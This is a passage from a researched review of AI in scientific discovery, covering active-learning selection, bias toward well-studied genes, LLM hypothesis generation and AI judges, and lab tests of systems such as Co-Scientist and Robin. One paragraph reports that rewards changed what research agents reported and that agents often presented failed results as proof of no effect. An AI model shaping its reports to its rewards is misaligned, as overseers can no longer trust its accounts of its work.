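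The two results are not hard to reconcile, because the studies measured success differently. Wang and colleagues counted the hits found during the search, while Williams and colleagues judged what the final model would recommend next. A greedy loop can find more hits along the way and still end with a model that makes worse recommendations. But the BRD4 study used a computer's estimate of binding instead of laboratory tests, and Williams and colleagues acknowledge earlier work in which uncertainty-based choice was poor at finding hits. They suspect that exploration helped so much in their study because the candidates were more varied than the training data.

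Mixing the two aims doesn't reliably help either. It was a good compromise in the CXCL9 study but no better than greedy choice in the BRD4 one. Serrano and colleagues added an uncertainty estimate to their rule in a replay of a tuberculosis screen, but the resulting model did no better on unfamiliar compounds than one trained on random picks, apparently because the early estimates were unreliable.

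How well a selection method works also depends on the circumstances in gene experiments. Zhang and colleagues tested eleven methods by replaying eight public screens, in which researchers had switched genes off or otherwise altered them. Their own method, which adjusts its selection rule as results arrive, had the best average rank (1.63) but came first on only four of the eight screens.

Some newer systems let an LLM choose which genes to test. Zhang and colleagues cite conflicting evidence on whether these agents learn from the experiments. One team shuffled the results it fed back to the agents and saw little change in their performance, while another found that feedback improved performance. An agent that does as well with shuffled results is relying on prior knowledge from the literature rather than on the experiments.

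Protein engineers have used a version of the loop for decades. In directed evolution, they make mutated versions of a protein, keep the best and mutate those again. Varying just ten positions in a protein allows about ten trillion sequences, because each position can hold any of 20 amino acids. *Linear Fitness Subspace in Protein Language Models Enables Sample-Efficient Directed Evolution* (2026) compared the upper-confidence-bound rule with greedy choice and with Thompson sampling, which picks at random in proportion to each candidate's chance of being best. The upper-confidence-bound rule balanced high scores and stable results most reliably. The paper's method first narrows the model's description of each protein to the features that seem to affect performance. Without this step, the rule could waste tests on proteins whose unusual features don't affect performance.

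A model's picks can have a good hit rate but very little variety. *Data-Efficient Active Learning Discovery of Transition Metal Photosensitizers* (2026) describes a search for light-activated drugs in which only 8 of 300 random molecules had the desired combination of properties. The model's picks moved much closer to the target range of properties but quickly clustered around one point within it.

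### Why famous genes rise to the top

Many tools that suggest disease genes start from annotations, database entries that record what a gene does, which proteins it interacts with and which diseases it may affect. The software often joins these entries into a network and looks for genes that lie close to the disease. A gene that has been studied a lot has more links, so it lies close to almost everything else in the network.

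*The Impact of Multifunctional Genes on "Guilt by Association" Analysis* (2011) predicted which genes were linked to genetic conditions using only the number of function labels each gene had. *Inferring novel gene-disease associations using Medical Subject Heading Over-representation Profiles* (2012) found that naming the most-studied genes predicted future gene–disease links better than chance. This makes future publications an unreliable test, because a tool can score well by predicting which genes biologists will study, whether or not it has learned any biology.

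Part of the effect is real, because some genes matter in many diseases. Not every tool depends heavily on connections, either. In *Graph neural network explanations reveal a topological signature of disease-associated hubs* (2026), a gene's number of links explained at most about 20% of the variation in its score, and almost none for two of the four methods.

LLMs can acquire the same bias from the text they train on. *Assessing the utility of large language models for phenotype-driven gene prioritization* (2024) asked several models to name the gene behind patients' symptoms. GPT-4 put the gene FOXG1 in its top ten in 22% of experiments, although it was not the correct gene for any patient. With one set of instructions, GPT-4 never named 88 of the 165 correct genes. *Survey and improvement strategies for gene prioritization with large language models* (Neeley, Qi and colleagues, 2025) gave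 models lists of up to 50 candidate genes to rank. The models tended to rank genes higher if they had more entries in ClinVar, a database of human genetic variants, or came earlier in the list. These are old models, and newer ones may be less prone to both errors.

Favouring known genes is often sensible for diagnosis, since most patients who get a diagnosis have a mutation already linked to disease, but it is a handicap for a laboratory looking for something new. The bias can also reinforce itself, because researchers already prefer to follow up well-studied genes, and each follow-up adds annotations that raise the gene's score next time. *Gene annotation bias impedes biomedical research* (Haynes, Tomczak and Khatri, 2018) traces the researchers' preference to unequal annotation.

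In drug screening, a model can find hits by favouring molecules that act on many proteins. *From Benchmarks to the Bench* (2026) tested models on choosing five molecules for a given protein. Random choice would average 0.61 hits per list. A baseline that ignored the protein and favoured generally active molecules averaged 1.29, ahead of the 0.91 from a model called UniDTI. Another model, BALM, beat random choice with 0.82, but its lists did just as well after the researchers swapped them between proteins, so it had found active molecules without matching them to the protein. Some models pass this easy check. Nesso-1's lists lost an average of 1.26 hits when the researchers assigned them to the wrong protein.

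### Ways to widen the search

The easiest fix is to choose each batch as a whole. If a laboratory tests the 384 compounds with the highest scores, many may be near-copies that succeed or fail together. A diversity-aware rule selects a more varied batch with slightly lower predicted value. In the tuberculosis replay by Serrano and colleagues, such a rule found hits at about the same rate as picking the top scorers, reached new kinds of hit sooner and produced a model that performed better on unfamiliar compounds.

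*ScreenShot* (2026) tested ways of choosing which drug combinations to measure. After 300 measurements, diverse batches that adapted to earlier results recovered 84.8% of the top hits in one dataset, compared with 75.8% for random choice. The gains in two other datasets were 4 to 7 percentage points. With only 100 measurements in one of those datasets, a single diverse batch chosen without feedback recovered 60.3%, compared with 57.6% for the adaptive method. Models may need more data than this before their predictions improve the choice of experiments.

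Other methods correct directly for the bias toward well-studied genes. *PhenoRank* (2018) compares a gene's score for the disease in question with its scores for simulated sets of symptoms, so a gene that scores well on everything gains no advantage. *Haploinsufficiency predictions without study bias* (2015) uses genome-wide measurements instead of hand-made annotations to predict which genes cause harm when one copy is lost. Its score did better than older, biased scores on test sets that included less-studied genes but worse on well-studied ones, so a developer who tested only on well-studied genes would have kept a biased score.

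Neeley and colleagues had their LLM rank genes in random groups of five and averaged the results over many groupings, which improved accuracy. Random grouping should cancel the effect of list order. It is less clear why it would cancel the effect of a gene's fame, since the LLM could rank a well-known gene higher in any group.

In *Accelerating science with human versus alien artificial intelligences*, Sourati and Evans (2021) train AI on which topics experts study as well as on what they have found. Their program builds a network that links researchers to the concepts in their papers. Somebody is likely to think of pairing a drug with a disease if a few steps connect them in this network, but probably not if the path is long.

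*Complementary artificial intelligence designed to augment human discovery* (2022) describes a later version of the program, with a setting that ranges from −1 to 1. At −1 the program proposes ideas that are very familiar to experts, and at 1 it proposes "alien" ones, in both cases regardless of merit. At 0 it selects ideas only for scientific plausibility. Settings between 0 and 1 are useful for exploration because an idea must be both plausible and unlikely to occur to anyone.

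*Accelerating science with human-aware artificial intelligence* (2023) reports that information about scientists greatly improved a program's predictions of future discoveries, as one would expect if discoveries depend on what scientists choose to study. When Sourati and Evans steered the program away from ideas that scientists were likely to pursue, they report, its hypotheses looked no less promising by their measures and outperformed published discoveries. That is encouraging, but signs of promise are weaker evidence than experiments. Scientists may also have avoided some of these ideas for good reasons they never published, such as a drug being too toxic to use.

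### What a hit rate leaves out

Suppose that 1,000 compounds in a library of 100,000 are active, and that a model picks 100 compounds, of which 40 work. Its hit rate is 40%, forty times the rate expected from random choice, but it has missed 960 active compounds. *EvoEGF-Mol* (2026) uses "hit rate" for the first measure and "hit fraction" for the share of known active molecules recovered, which here is 4%. A project that needs one good starting point may care only about the hit rate. To judge whether AI narrows the search, a reader also needs the hit fraction and some measure of how much the 40 hits differ from one another in structure.

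A hit rate among the model's picks also doesn't show how accurate the model is on everything else. The picks are the cases where the model was most confident or where a test was expected to be most informative, and the laboratory never learns whether the low scores were right. The hit rate also depends on how far down the ranking the laboratory tests. In the search that *El Agente Fármaco* reanalysed, 52% of the 50 best-ranked tested compounds were hits, compared with 39% of those tested from the top 10,000 ranks and 19.6% of all 1,521 tested. The library held 1.7 billion molecules, and *El Agente Fármaco* rightly warns that none of these rates estimates performance across it.

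Retraining can preserve the gap, because the new results come only from regions the model chose. Human choice isn't neutral either. Serrano and colleagues trained one model on plates that active learning had selected and another on a similar number of compounds from investigators' plates. Even after they removed hits from the first set so that both sets had the same share of hits, the active-learning model separated active from inactive compounds much better (0.77 against 0.40, where 0.5 is chance). The other model had apparently learned something misleading from the investigators' plates.

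A laboratory can find out what it is missing by testing some compounds at random, including ones with low scores, but this takes many tests. In the invented library above, 300 random tests among the rejected compounds would turn up about three hits. Even if those tests found none, there could still be roughly 1,000 missed hits. In the platelet search, one of 87 randomly chosen compounds was a hit, and DeMeo and colleagues calculate a plausible range of 0.2% to 6.2% for the hit rate.

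Replays of old screens avoid this problem because every compound's result is already known, but they can't reveal anything the original screen left out. Testing the model on later results is a partial substitute. When Serrano and colleagues did this with 10,540 compounds, 11% of the predicted hits were real, and the model found 65% of all the hits. Both figures cover only compounds from plates that had already been chosen for screening.

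Hit rates from different projects are also hard to compare. *An efficient computational chemistry approach to generating negative data for drug discovery* (2026) reports that random screens mostly have hit rates well below 1%, and that one found only 51 hits in 284,220 tests. A 5% hit rate could be excellent for one protein and ordinary for another. The paper also suggests that screens with no hits usually go unreported, which would make published hit rates higher than those laboratories usually get.

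## AI-generated hypotheses compared with scientists' own

Active learning chooses from an existing list of candidates, but an LLM can draw up the list itself. A researcher could ask it, for example, why gut bacteria shorten the lives of fruit flies in some studies and lengthen them in others, and get as many explanations as they request. Its effect on research depends on how its proposals compare with what scientists would have thought of themselves, and on which of its proposals they pursue.

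The largest comparison so far is Bao, Wu and colleagues' *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (2026), since retitled *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*. They collected 121,640 preprints from 2023 onwards, 68% of them in biology, 20% in medicine, and the rest in chemistry and the social sciences. An LLM extracted the authors' hypotheses from each paper and wrote a short summary of the background and the puzzle. The team then gave only the summary to 26 LLMs and asked each for as many hypotheses as the authors had stated.

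### How the study hid the authors' answers

A summary that includes the question "does A increase B?" nearly gives away the hypothesis that A increases B. To detect such leaks, the team had an LLM reword 1,000 of the authors' hypotheses in 20 ways each and measured how similar each rewording was to the original. On a scale where 1 means identical, 95% of the rewordings scored above 0.82, so the team discarded any summary containing a sentence that scored above that cutoff.

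Two graduate students then checked 300 of the surviving summaries for hints about the direction of the authors' hypothesis. One judged that 92% contained no hint, and the other judged that 82% contained none. They disagreed mainly about puzzles that include a goal, such as how to clear the damaged tumour cells that remain after chemotherapy. That wording reveals that the authors hope to clear the cells, but not which drug they have in mind. Some models may also have been trained on the papers, although the team avoided arXiv, the preprint server whose papers are most common in training data.

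The team invited 112,101 authors to judge the AI's ideas, and about 6% took part. Each author received five hypotheses based on their own paper and scored them from 1 to 9 on novelty, feasibility, probability of being true and willingness to pursue them in a future paper. A comprehension test and some exclusions left 25,139 sets of ratings from 5,259 authors. These authors were similar in age, output, citations and earlier work with AI to those who didn't reply, but they may have felt differently about AI.

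The authors knew that AI had written the hypotheses, and they didn't rate their own, so the scores can't show whose ideas were better. The scores also don't measure a model's typical output, because the team sent each author the five hypotheses that differed most from one another. All 26 models are fairly old by now. Nineteen are non-reasoning models such as GPT-4o, and seven are reasoning models such as o3 and DeepSeek R1. Two of those seven can search the web.

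### How much the models' ideas vary

Non-reasoning models tended to produce similar hypotheses. Bao and colleagues measured this with embeddings, which represent texts as lists of numbers so that a computer can compare how similar they are. For a given paper, two non-reasoning models' hypotheses were usually closer to each other than to the human authors'. Models from the same company were no more alike than models from different companies. The team calls this similarity a hivemind, after *Artificial Hivemind*, a 2025 paper by Jiang and colleagues about how alike LLMs' answers to open-ended questions are.

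Reasoning models did much better. The team treated each hypothesis as a step away from the puzzle that prompted it and measured how much those steps varied across papers. On one version of the measure, reasoning models had a spread of 0.15 and non-reasoning models 0.09. The reasoning models' spread did not differ significantly from that of human authors. This doesn't prove the two are equal, but it does mean that the phrase "lacks the imagination to diverge" in the original title fits only the non-reasoning models.

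In a check on 10,000 papers, Bao and colleagues gave the models each paper's introduction instead of the short summary. The new hypotheses were very close to the old ones, at a median distance of 0.008, compared with 11 to 13 between hypotheses for unrelated papers. The team takes this as a sign that the summaries had left out nothing important. It also suggests that describing a problem differently hardly changes what a model proposes, so twenty laboratories that gave the same model the same problem might get much the same idea.

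The comparison probably makes the ideas seem to have changed less than they did. Hypotheses for unrelated papers concern different subjects, and embeddings reflect a text's subject more strongly than the mechanism it proposes. A fairer comparison would use the differences between hypotheses from several human teams working on the same problem. That isn't possible with this study's data, because each preprint comes from only one team.

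### Predictions that nothing will happen

Scientists sometimes predict that an expected effect is absent. Bao and colleagues call this a substantive null hypothesis, to distinguish it from a statistical null hypothesis, which researchers state only to test against. In the fruit-fly example, the human authors proposed that gut bacteria shorten life on a protein-rich diet and lengthen it on a protein-poor one. Gemma 3 12B, a small Google model, proposed that the bacteria make no difference once the flies take in the same nutrients. If a null like this holds up, it is useful because other laboratories can stop looking for the effect.

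The scientists had predicted a null result for about 0.8% of the puzzles. Every model predicted one less often, nearly always in fewer than 0.4% of cases. Neither web search nor longer inputs closed the gap. In a second sample of 10,000 journal articles with no preprint version, the scientists' rate was about 1.0% and no model exceeded 0.35%.

The abstract of the paper's first version included the claim that "no model class spontaneously proposes null hypotheses", but the results showed only that models did so less often than people. The current version makes this weaker claim, which the data support.

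All 26 models predicted null results less often than the authors did, so the direction of the gap is probably right. The exact ratio could easily be off, because both rates are very low. A model would match the authors by predicting only a handful more nulls per thousand puzzles. The software that detected the nulls was 99.5% accurate on a test set that was half nulls, but nulls make up less than 1% of real hypotheses, so a few false alarms per thousand could account for a good share of the nulls it finds.

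The models predicted a null more often when the authors had. At least one of the 26 models did so for 9.4% of those puzzles, about five times the rate across all puzzles.

Bao and colleagues think the shortage of nulls comes from the training data, which include few failed experiments because scientists seldom publish them. Researchers who rely on LLMs may then propose even fewer nulls. The training data explanation is plausible, but the instructions may also have contributed. The prompt specified "publishable" hypotheses, and journals favour positive results. Phrasing puzzles as goals also implies that something will work.

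Unlike the models, the scientists had also seen the data before they wrote their preprints, so some of their "predictions" of no effect may have begun as failures to find one. The team compared three models before and after they were trained to follow instructions. This training cut the number of predictions of no effect by 71% in one model and 91% in another, but raised it by 3% in the third, so it doesn't seem to be the general reason models make so few.

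### Which suggestions scientists would pursue

Scientists leaned towards the safer suggestions. When a scientist rated one hypothesis a point more likely to be true than the others they had seen, their willingness to pursue it was about 0.31 points higher on the nine-point scale. The increase was 0.13 for an extra point of feasibility and 0.12 for an extra point of novelty. The preference for probable ideas was a little stronger in biology and medicine (about 0.33) than in the social sciences (0.27). Bao and colleagues suggest this may be because failed experiments cost more in the life sciences.

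Authors also preferred hypotheses that resembled their own, rating them as more feasible and more likely to be true, though less novel. They had already done the study, so if their data supported their own hypothesis, they had good reason to favor a similar one from an AI, though vanity could also explain the preference. Even among hypotheses with the same ratings, authors still preferred those more similar to their own. A rise of 0.1 in similarity was associated with about 0.13 points more willingness.

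Senior scientists rated the quality of AI ideas about the same as junior scientists did, but they were less willing to pursue them. The gap in willingness was small, about 0.16 points between the least and most cited researchers in a field. Having worked with AI before made no measurable difference to willingness once quality ratings were taken into account.

These scores reflect only what scientists said they would do. A scientist who lacked the funding or suitable mice to test a good idea might score it low, and one who gave it a 9 might never pursue it.

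### What happens when people carry out the ideas

Research ideas can seem better as proposals than they do once carried out. The best evidence comes from natural language processing, a branch of computer science, where Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2025) ran a blind comparison with more than 100 researchers. According to *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), reviewers judged the LLM's ideas more novel but less feasible than the researchers'. When experts then carried out ideas of both kinds, the LLM's advantage disappeared.

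*AI hypotheses lag human* (2025), a news report on the follow-up, gives the scores on a ten-point scale. The AI ideas fell from 5.4 before the work to 3.4 after it, while the human ideas fell from 4.6 to 4.0. Si told the reporter that "some reviewers can get fooled by how exciting certain words sound" when the underlying idea is a known technique. The report also mentions a separate study of 50 AI hypotheses, in which human judges considered a third plagiarised, another third partly borrowed, and only two hypotheses mostly novel.

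AI-generated hypotheses could fare better or worse in biomedicine than in computer science. A computer scientist can test an idea in weeks, while a biologist may need a year and a colony of mice, so first impressions of an idea matter more in biology. Researchers have confirmed some AI hypotheses in laboratory experiments, but these successes don't show how scientists' own hypotheses would have done in the same tests.

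More recent systems can carry out a whole research project, at least in computing. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), agents worked on the questions behind two human papers on AI, and the researchers who wrote those papers reviewed the results. On a scale from 1 to 6, they gave one agent's paper a 2 and the other a 1. One reviewer said the agent had tried a few signals without success and concluded that no such signal existed. The reviewers may have been hard on a rival answer to their own question, but both named specific faults, including poorly motivated experiments and a lack of novelty.

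*A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes a much larger trial with agents, led by Ahmad, Schmidgall and colleagues, that ended in November 2026. For twelve weeks, 35 human laboratories ran 936 agents that shared a preprint server, wrote 936 studies and reviewed each other's papers. People supplied the topics, hardware and budgets but were not supposed to write code or edit the papers. Most of the experiments were on small language models, so the agents could check every result by running code, which is rarely possible in biology.

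Two AI judges compared 202 of the agents' papers with 202 human preprints from the same months, without knowing who had written each one. On a ten-point scale, the agents' papers scored about two points higher for rigour and for matching their claims to their evidence, but 0.39 lower for novelty and 0.30 lower for significance. The agents' overall lead came entirely from one laboratory with a structured system for replicating results. Papers from the other 34 laboratories did not differ significantly from the human ones.

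The agents looked much less original in a second comparison, which covered papers on continual learning (how a model can learn new things without forgetting old ones). In that comparison, 90% of the human papers introduced a new method, phenomenon, test or problem, compared with 20% of the agents' studies. This is presumably the basis for Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* (2026), which reports that the agents introduced "far fewer novel concepts". The difference is partly a selection effect, because the human papers had all been accepted at major conferences, where reviewers look for new methods, while the agents' studies had not been through any such selection.

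The agents readily reported that an idea had failed. Only 22.6% of their studies found support for the main hypothesis, and the agents cited negative results as often as positive ones once both earned the same credit. This suggests that rewards can change what an agent reports. It doesn't contradict Bao and colleagues, who counted predictions of no effect rather than findings of no effect. In 68% of the 552 abstracts with null results, the agents treated the failure to find an effect as proof that there wasn't one, a mistake human authors also often make.

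### Whether AI can judge the ideas

Software can propose thousands of hypotheses, and developers often use another LLM to sort them. Bao and colleagues used three LLMs to score the hypotheses that the authors had rated. The correlation with the authors' ratings never exceeded 0.35 on any dimension, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The LLMs scored nearly every hypothesis slightly above the middle of the scale, and instructing them to use the extremes barely helped.

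The team also tested the judges on pairs of hypotheses to which the same author had given different ratings. The table shows how often each method picked the hypothesis the author preferred.

| Method | Novelty | Feasibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM judge with web search, scoring each hypothesis separately | 43% | 41% | 55% |
| Same judge, comparing the two directly | 61% | 59% | 61% |
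| One of the best existing models of human preferences | 49% | 53% | 55% |
| Model trained on biologists' ratings, tested on biology | 69% | 62% | 67% |

Guessing would score 50%. The first row falls below that on two dimensions, probably because the judge often gave both hypotheses the same score and so picked neither. Direct comparison looks much better, but the judge's choices changed when the team reworded the question without changing its meaning.

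Human experts often disagree with each other too. From reviews of 26,731 conference papers, Bao and colleagues calculate that a second reviewer ranks two papers in the same order as the first about 61% of the time. They conclude that existing AI judges fall short of this, although in their own figures, AI judges that make direct comparisons roughly match it. The 61% is also only a rough benchmark for judging biomedical hypotheses, because it comes from reviews of whole papers at conferences that are mostly about computing.

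The model trained on biologists' ratings did best, so biologists' taste is at least partly predictable. But a model that learns biologists' current tastes will also learn their preference for probable ideas. A laboratory that used it to filter suggestions could lose the unusual ideas it had hoped AI would supply.

AI judges may also overrate AI hypotheses. On 5,000 puzzles, DeepSeek R1 gave AI hypotheses an average novelty score of 7.3 and the scientists' own 6.2. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave them 6.7 and 4.4. Both judges scored the two groups almost equally on feasibility and probability. These scores can't show whether the judges were biased or the AI hypotheses really were more novel. Human reviewers in the computer-science comparison did find the AI ideas more novel. Still, the scores make the 936-agent result a little more convincing, because its judges were Gemini models and yet rated the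 human papers as more novel.

The agents were much better reviewers when they could run the code. Maier reports that referees who saw only the text caught the flaw in 11 of 16 faulty drafts, but raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions. They couldn't tell whether an author had admitted a weakness or hidden it. One agent turned 276 criticisms into scripts and ran them on the data. About half of the major criticisms (77 of 156) overturned the paper's main conclusion. A biomedical hypothesis usually has no data to run a script on until somebody does the experiment, so reviewers can judge only the text.

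### From varied suggestions to a narrow field

Varied suggestions can still produce a narrow field. Suppose a hundred laboratories each study a different disease and ask a model for five ideas. Each list is varied but includes one idea about inflammation. If that idea always looks the safest and each laboratory picks the safest, all hundred end up studying inflammation. Bao and colleagues offer this kind of filtering as one reason why reasoning models could match human authors in the diversity of their ideas while research that uses AI covers less ground.

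The puzzles in their study also came from people, so it didn't test whether the models would choose interesting questions themselves. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* cites a study in which research agents explored a narrower range of questions than people do. In the 936-agent project, controlled trials showed that agents that could see each other's scores converged on an early leader, much as the scientists in the streetlight model all settle for the first decent project.

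*Artificial intelligences and human scientists exhibit complementary strengths in theory building* (2026) compared 25 LLMs with 13 senior researchers and 60 doctoral scholars in a social-science experiment. The LLMs beat most of the people on most tasks, and raters who didn't know the source gave the LLMs' theories higher marks. But the human theories were more diverse. Combining predictions helps most when their errors differ, and it improved accuracy more for the humans than for the LLMs.

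Bao and colleagues use a standard formula to show how much shared mistakes can cost. If n studies of one question have errors with correlation ρ, together they are worth only

n ÷ [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

independent studies. With ρ at 0.2, ten studies are worth 3.6, and even a million are worth only five. In the team's simulation, AI multiplies the number of studies but also makes their errors more alike and hides more null results, so knowledge peaks at a moderate level of AI use. They present this as an illustration. The peak follows from those assumptions, and nobody has measured how far AI really raises ρ in biomedicine.

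They also looked for signs of narrowing in the literature, using 38.9 million papers in medicine and the social sciences from 2010 to 2025. Software checked every sentence of each abstract for a statement that something had no effect or made no difference. On average, 74% of medical abstracts and 77% of social-science abstracts contained no such statement. The share without one had been falling, perhaps because of reforms that encourage scientists to publish negative results. It rose sharply after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, and more so in medicine, where AI is more common.

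Embeddings of the same papers showed that the average subject of each field shifted faster after 2022. In medicine, the average distance of papers from this average subject grew briefly and then shrank, which is consistent with narrowing.

The timing is consistent with an effect of LLMs but doesn't establish one, because the analysis doesn't identify which papers used them. Many other things changed in those years. The rise and fall of COVID-19 research, for example, could have shifted both the centre and the spread of medical research. Larger datasets also make it easier to find some significant effect, so a move towards data-rich topics would leave fewer null results to report, whether or not researchers used LLMs.

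ChatGPT was also released too late to influence the hypotheses in many of the first papers published after it, since clinical studies published in early 2023 usually tested hypotheses chosen years before. Help with writing could have affected papers within weeks, so Bao and colleagues tested that explanation by having an LLM polish 100,000 abstracts from 2019. The share of null statements stayed the same. But the abstracts came from arXiv, which mostly covers computing, mathematics and physics, and the LLM was told not to change the content. Authors who ask for a more exciting abstract might get a different result. To separate these explanations, researchers would need reliable records of which papers used an LLM and at what stage. Bao and colleagues suggest that honest disclosure statements could provide them.

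## Laboratory demonstrations of AI-led discovery

Since 2025, several teams have tested ideas from research agents in the laboratory, and some of the ideas have held up. These demonstrations are the most direct evidence that AI can contribute to discovery, because they test whether a particular idea was right, which counting papers can't do. Headlines tend to leave out details that readers need to judge the results: how many candidates the team tested, who chose them, whether the idea was new, whether a scientist had an equal chance of finding it, and whether another laboratory got the same result.

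### Liver drugs picked by software and by a professor

Co-Scientist is Google's system for generating hypotheses, built on its Gemini LLMs. A scientist types in a research goal. Some agents propose hypotheses from the literature, others criticise them, and a ranking agent compares them in a tournament with Elo ratings, as in chess. More agents then revise the hypotheses and return them to the tournament. Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, report that the ratings keep rising as the tournament goes on. Because the system produces these ratings itself, the rise is weak evidence of quality. Human experts also ranked the output of Co-Scientist and three other models on 11 biomedical problems, from 1 (best) to 4. Co-Scientist came first with an average rank of 2.36, only slightly better than the 2.5 expected from random ordering.

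The best-known experiment concerns liver fibrosis, the build-up of scar tissue in a damaged liver. Guan, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *AI‐Assisted Drug Re‐Purposing for Human Liver Fibrosis*, asked Co-Scientist how epigenetic changes, which alter a gene's activity but not its sequence, might drive the scarring. It suggested testing drugs against three kinds of protein, HDACs, DNMT1 and BRD4. Gary Peltz, the Stanford professor who led the study, reviewed the literature and picked two other targets, EZH2 and SMARCA2/4.

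The team tested the drugs on organoids, tiny liver-like tissues grown from human stem cells. A signalling protein makes the organoids scar, and their collagen-producing cells glow, so a camera can follow the damage. Vorinostat, a cancer drug that blocks HDACs, and all three BRD4 drugs prevented scarring without poisoning the cells. The DNMT1 drug didn't work and was toxic, and neither of Peltz's choices worked.

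Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) retells this experiment as a contest in which the software beat decades of expertise. Few studies put a scientist's picks through the same test as the AI's, so this one is more informative than most, but it included only five targets. If the two good targets had been distributed at random among the five, both would have been Co-Scientist's picks 30% of the time. The team tried three drugs against BRD4 but only one against each of Peltz's targets, so a poor drug could have made a good target look bad. Co-Scientist also had human help. According to Gottweis and colleagues, experts selected its three hypotheses from the top of its ranking.

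The ideas were not very new either. Guan and colleagues write that nobody had considered vorinostat as a treatment for liver fibrosis, but they cite earlier studies in which it reduced fibrosis in rodents. Ding, Hah and colleagues had published *BRD4 is a novel therapeutic target for liver fibrosis* in 2015. Peltz's choice of EZH2 also rested on mouse studies. Peltz and the software both chose targets that already had some support in the literature, and in this case the software chose better. Choosing well among such targets is useful, but it is a different skill from coming up with a new idea.

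The organoids lack immune cells, which are important in liver disease. Guan and colleagues also point out that many anti-scarring drugs have looked good at this stage and then failed in patients. Vorinostat is at a much earlier stage than rentosertib, an AI-discovered drug for lung scarring now in a phase 3 trial.

### An answer the bacteriologists already had

José Penadés and colleagues at Imperial College London spent most of a decade studying how cf-PICIs, pieces of mobile DNA that carry antibiotic resistance genes, come to appear in many species of bacteria. The team worked out that cf-PICIs acquire tails from different viruses and use them to get into different hosts. In 2024, before publishing this, Penadés described the problem to Google's Co-Scientist. Two days later it returned five ranked explanations, and the first was the team's own. Penadés emailed Google to ask whether it had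 access to his computer, which it did not.

Penadés, quoted in Imperial College London's *Google’s AI co-scientist could enhance research, say Imperial researchers*, says the team deliberately gave the model a question the researchers had already explored. This is a better test than most because the answer was unpublished, so the model can't have memorised it.

There is disagreement about how much of the answer had already been published. In 2023 the team published a paper showing that these elements take tails from viruses, and Co-Scientist was given that paper. At the time, the researchers thought an element could take a tail only from a virus infecting the same cell. They later discovered that it can also pick up loose tails outside the cell. Gottweis and colleagues describe the input as "only minimal background information", which seems to understate it, since the prompt included much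 of the answer. Penadés has said that all the pieces had been published, but in different places, and that the system put them together.

The software may have done well because it didn't make the assumption that had held the humans back. But a system that doesn't account for the supposed limits of a mechanism will also suggest ideas that those limits really do rule out, and one success doesn't show how often that happens.

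Live Science's *Google's AI 'co-scientist' cracked 10-year superbug problem in just 2 days* compares ten years of research, including the experiments that proved the hypothesis, with two days of work by Co-Scientist, which ran no experiments. A laboratory given the five explanations at the start would still have had to find out which was right. Testing the right one first might have saved years, as Google DeepMind suggests, but only if the researchers had been willing to doubt their own assumption.

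Another of the five hypotheses may prove a fairer test of discovery. According to Macao News, Penadés's team had never considered it and began to work on it.

### Leukaemia drugs with nothing to compare them to

Gottweis and colleagues also used Co-Scientist to look for existing drugs that might treat acute myeloid leukaemia, a fast-moving blood cancer. Oncologists chose five of its 30 top-ranked suggestions to test. Three slowed the growth of leukaemia cells in a dish. One of these, binimetinib, had already shown limited benefit in a trial in patients whose leukaemia had returned or resisted treatment. Co-Scientist proposed giving it earlier in the disease instead.

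The team then asked for candidates with no earlier laboratory evidence against this leukaemia. Experts chose three from the new list, and only KIRA6 worked. It halved the growth of one leukaemia cell line at 10 nanomolar, while non-cancerous control cells needed 180 nanomolar for the same effect. The paper highlights this 18-fold gap. However, two of the other three leukaemia lines needed 870 and 1,750 nanomolar, about five and ten times as much as the control cells. If these results apply to patients, the drug would harm healthy cells more than the cancer in people whose leukaemia responds like those two lines.

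The result of three out of five is hard to interpret because the team tested no drugs chosen by the oncologists alone and none chosen at random. Many drugs, particularly cancer drugs, kill leukaemia cells in a dish, so three may be no more than the oncologists would have found with the same list of approved drugs and no AI. DeMeo and colleagues included random compounds in their platelet search, which took 87 extra tests but made that result far easier to interpret.

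The same objection applies to the drug combinations. The team tested seven that Co-Scientist had proposed. In one cell line, the drugs mostly strengthened each other's effects. In the other, the drugs in some combinations strengthened each other's effects, while those in others weakened them.

### Robin and the Virtual Lab

The non-profit laboratory FutureHouse built Robin, an agent system that also interprets results. According to Clinical Laboratory International, two of its agents, Crow and Falcon, search the literature, and a third, Finch, analyses laboratory data and can propose the next experiment. In *A multi-agent system for automating scientific discovery* (2026), Ghareeb and colleagues used Robin to look for a treatment for dry macular degeneration, a common cause of sight loss in older people.

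Robin suggested helping a layer of cells behind the retina clear away debris and listed drugs that might do this. Scientists tested a first batch on cultured cells. One drug, from a class called ROCK inhibitors, looked promising, so Robin proposed an experiment to see which genes the drug switched on, and then suggested a second batch of drugs. The best was ripasudil, another ROCK inhibitor, which doctors in Japan already prescribe for glaucoma.

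In a commentary published with the paper, Olivier Elemento of Weill Cornell Medicine called this kind of work "a laboratory discovery cycle with AI involved in every step". That is accurate, but the AI did not work alone. *A Process-Centric Survey of AI for Scientific Discovery Through the EXHYTE Framework* explains that people ran the experiments and uploaded the data. Unlike a system such as Co-Scientist, Robin used lab results to change its next suggestion.

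Ghareeb and colleagues say that nobody had proposed ripasudil for dry macular degeneration before. The claim is narrow, since other scientists have studied ROCK inhibitors in related eye conditions. *RPE With ROCK-Mediated Epithelial-Mesenchymal Transition as a Key Contributor of Subretinal Fibrosis* reports that ripasudil injections reduced scar-forming tissue by 43% to 47% in the eyes of mice with laser injuries that imitate the "wet" form of the disease. The result makes ripasudil look more interesting as an eye drug, but it doesn't repeat Robin's experiment. A repeat would have to measure debris clearance in the same kind of cells, and a useful next step would be to measure it in an animal with a condition like the dry form.

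In the Virtual Lab, LLM agents play the members of a research group, including a principal investigator, specialists and a critic, and hold meetings on an agenda that a human sets. Swanson, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *The Virtual Lab of AI agents designs new SARS-CoV-2 nanobodies*, asked the group to design nanobodies (small antibody fragments) that would bind to recent variants of the COVID-19 virus. The agents decided to modify four existing nanobodies rather than start from scratch. The procedure they built around three specialised programs, including a version of AlphaFold, produced 92 designs.

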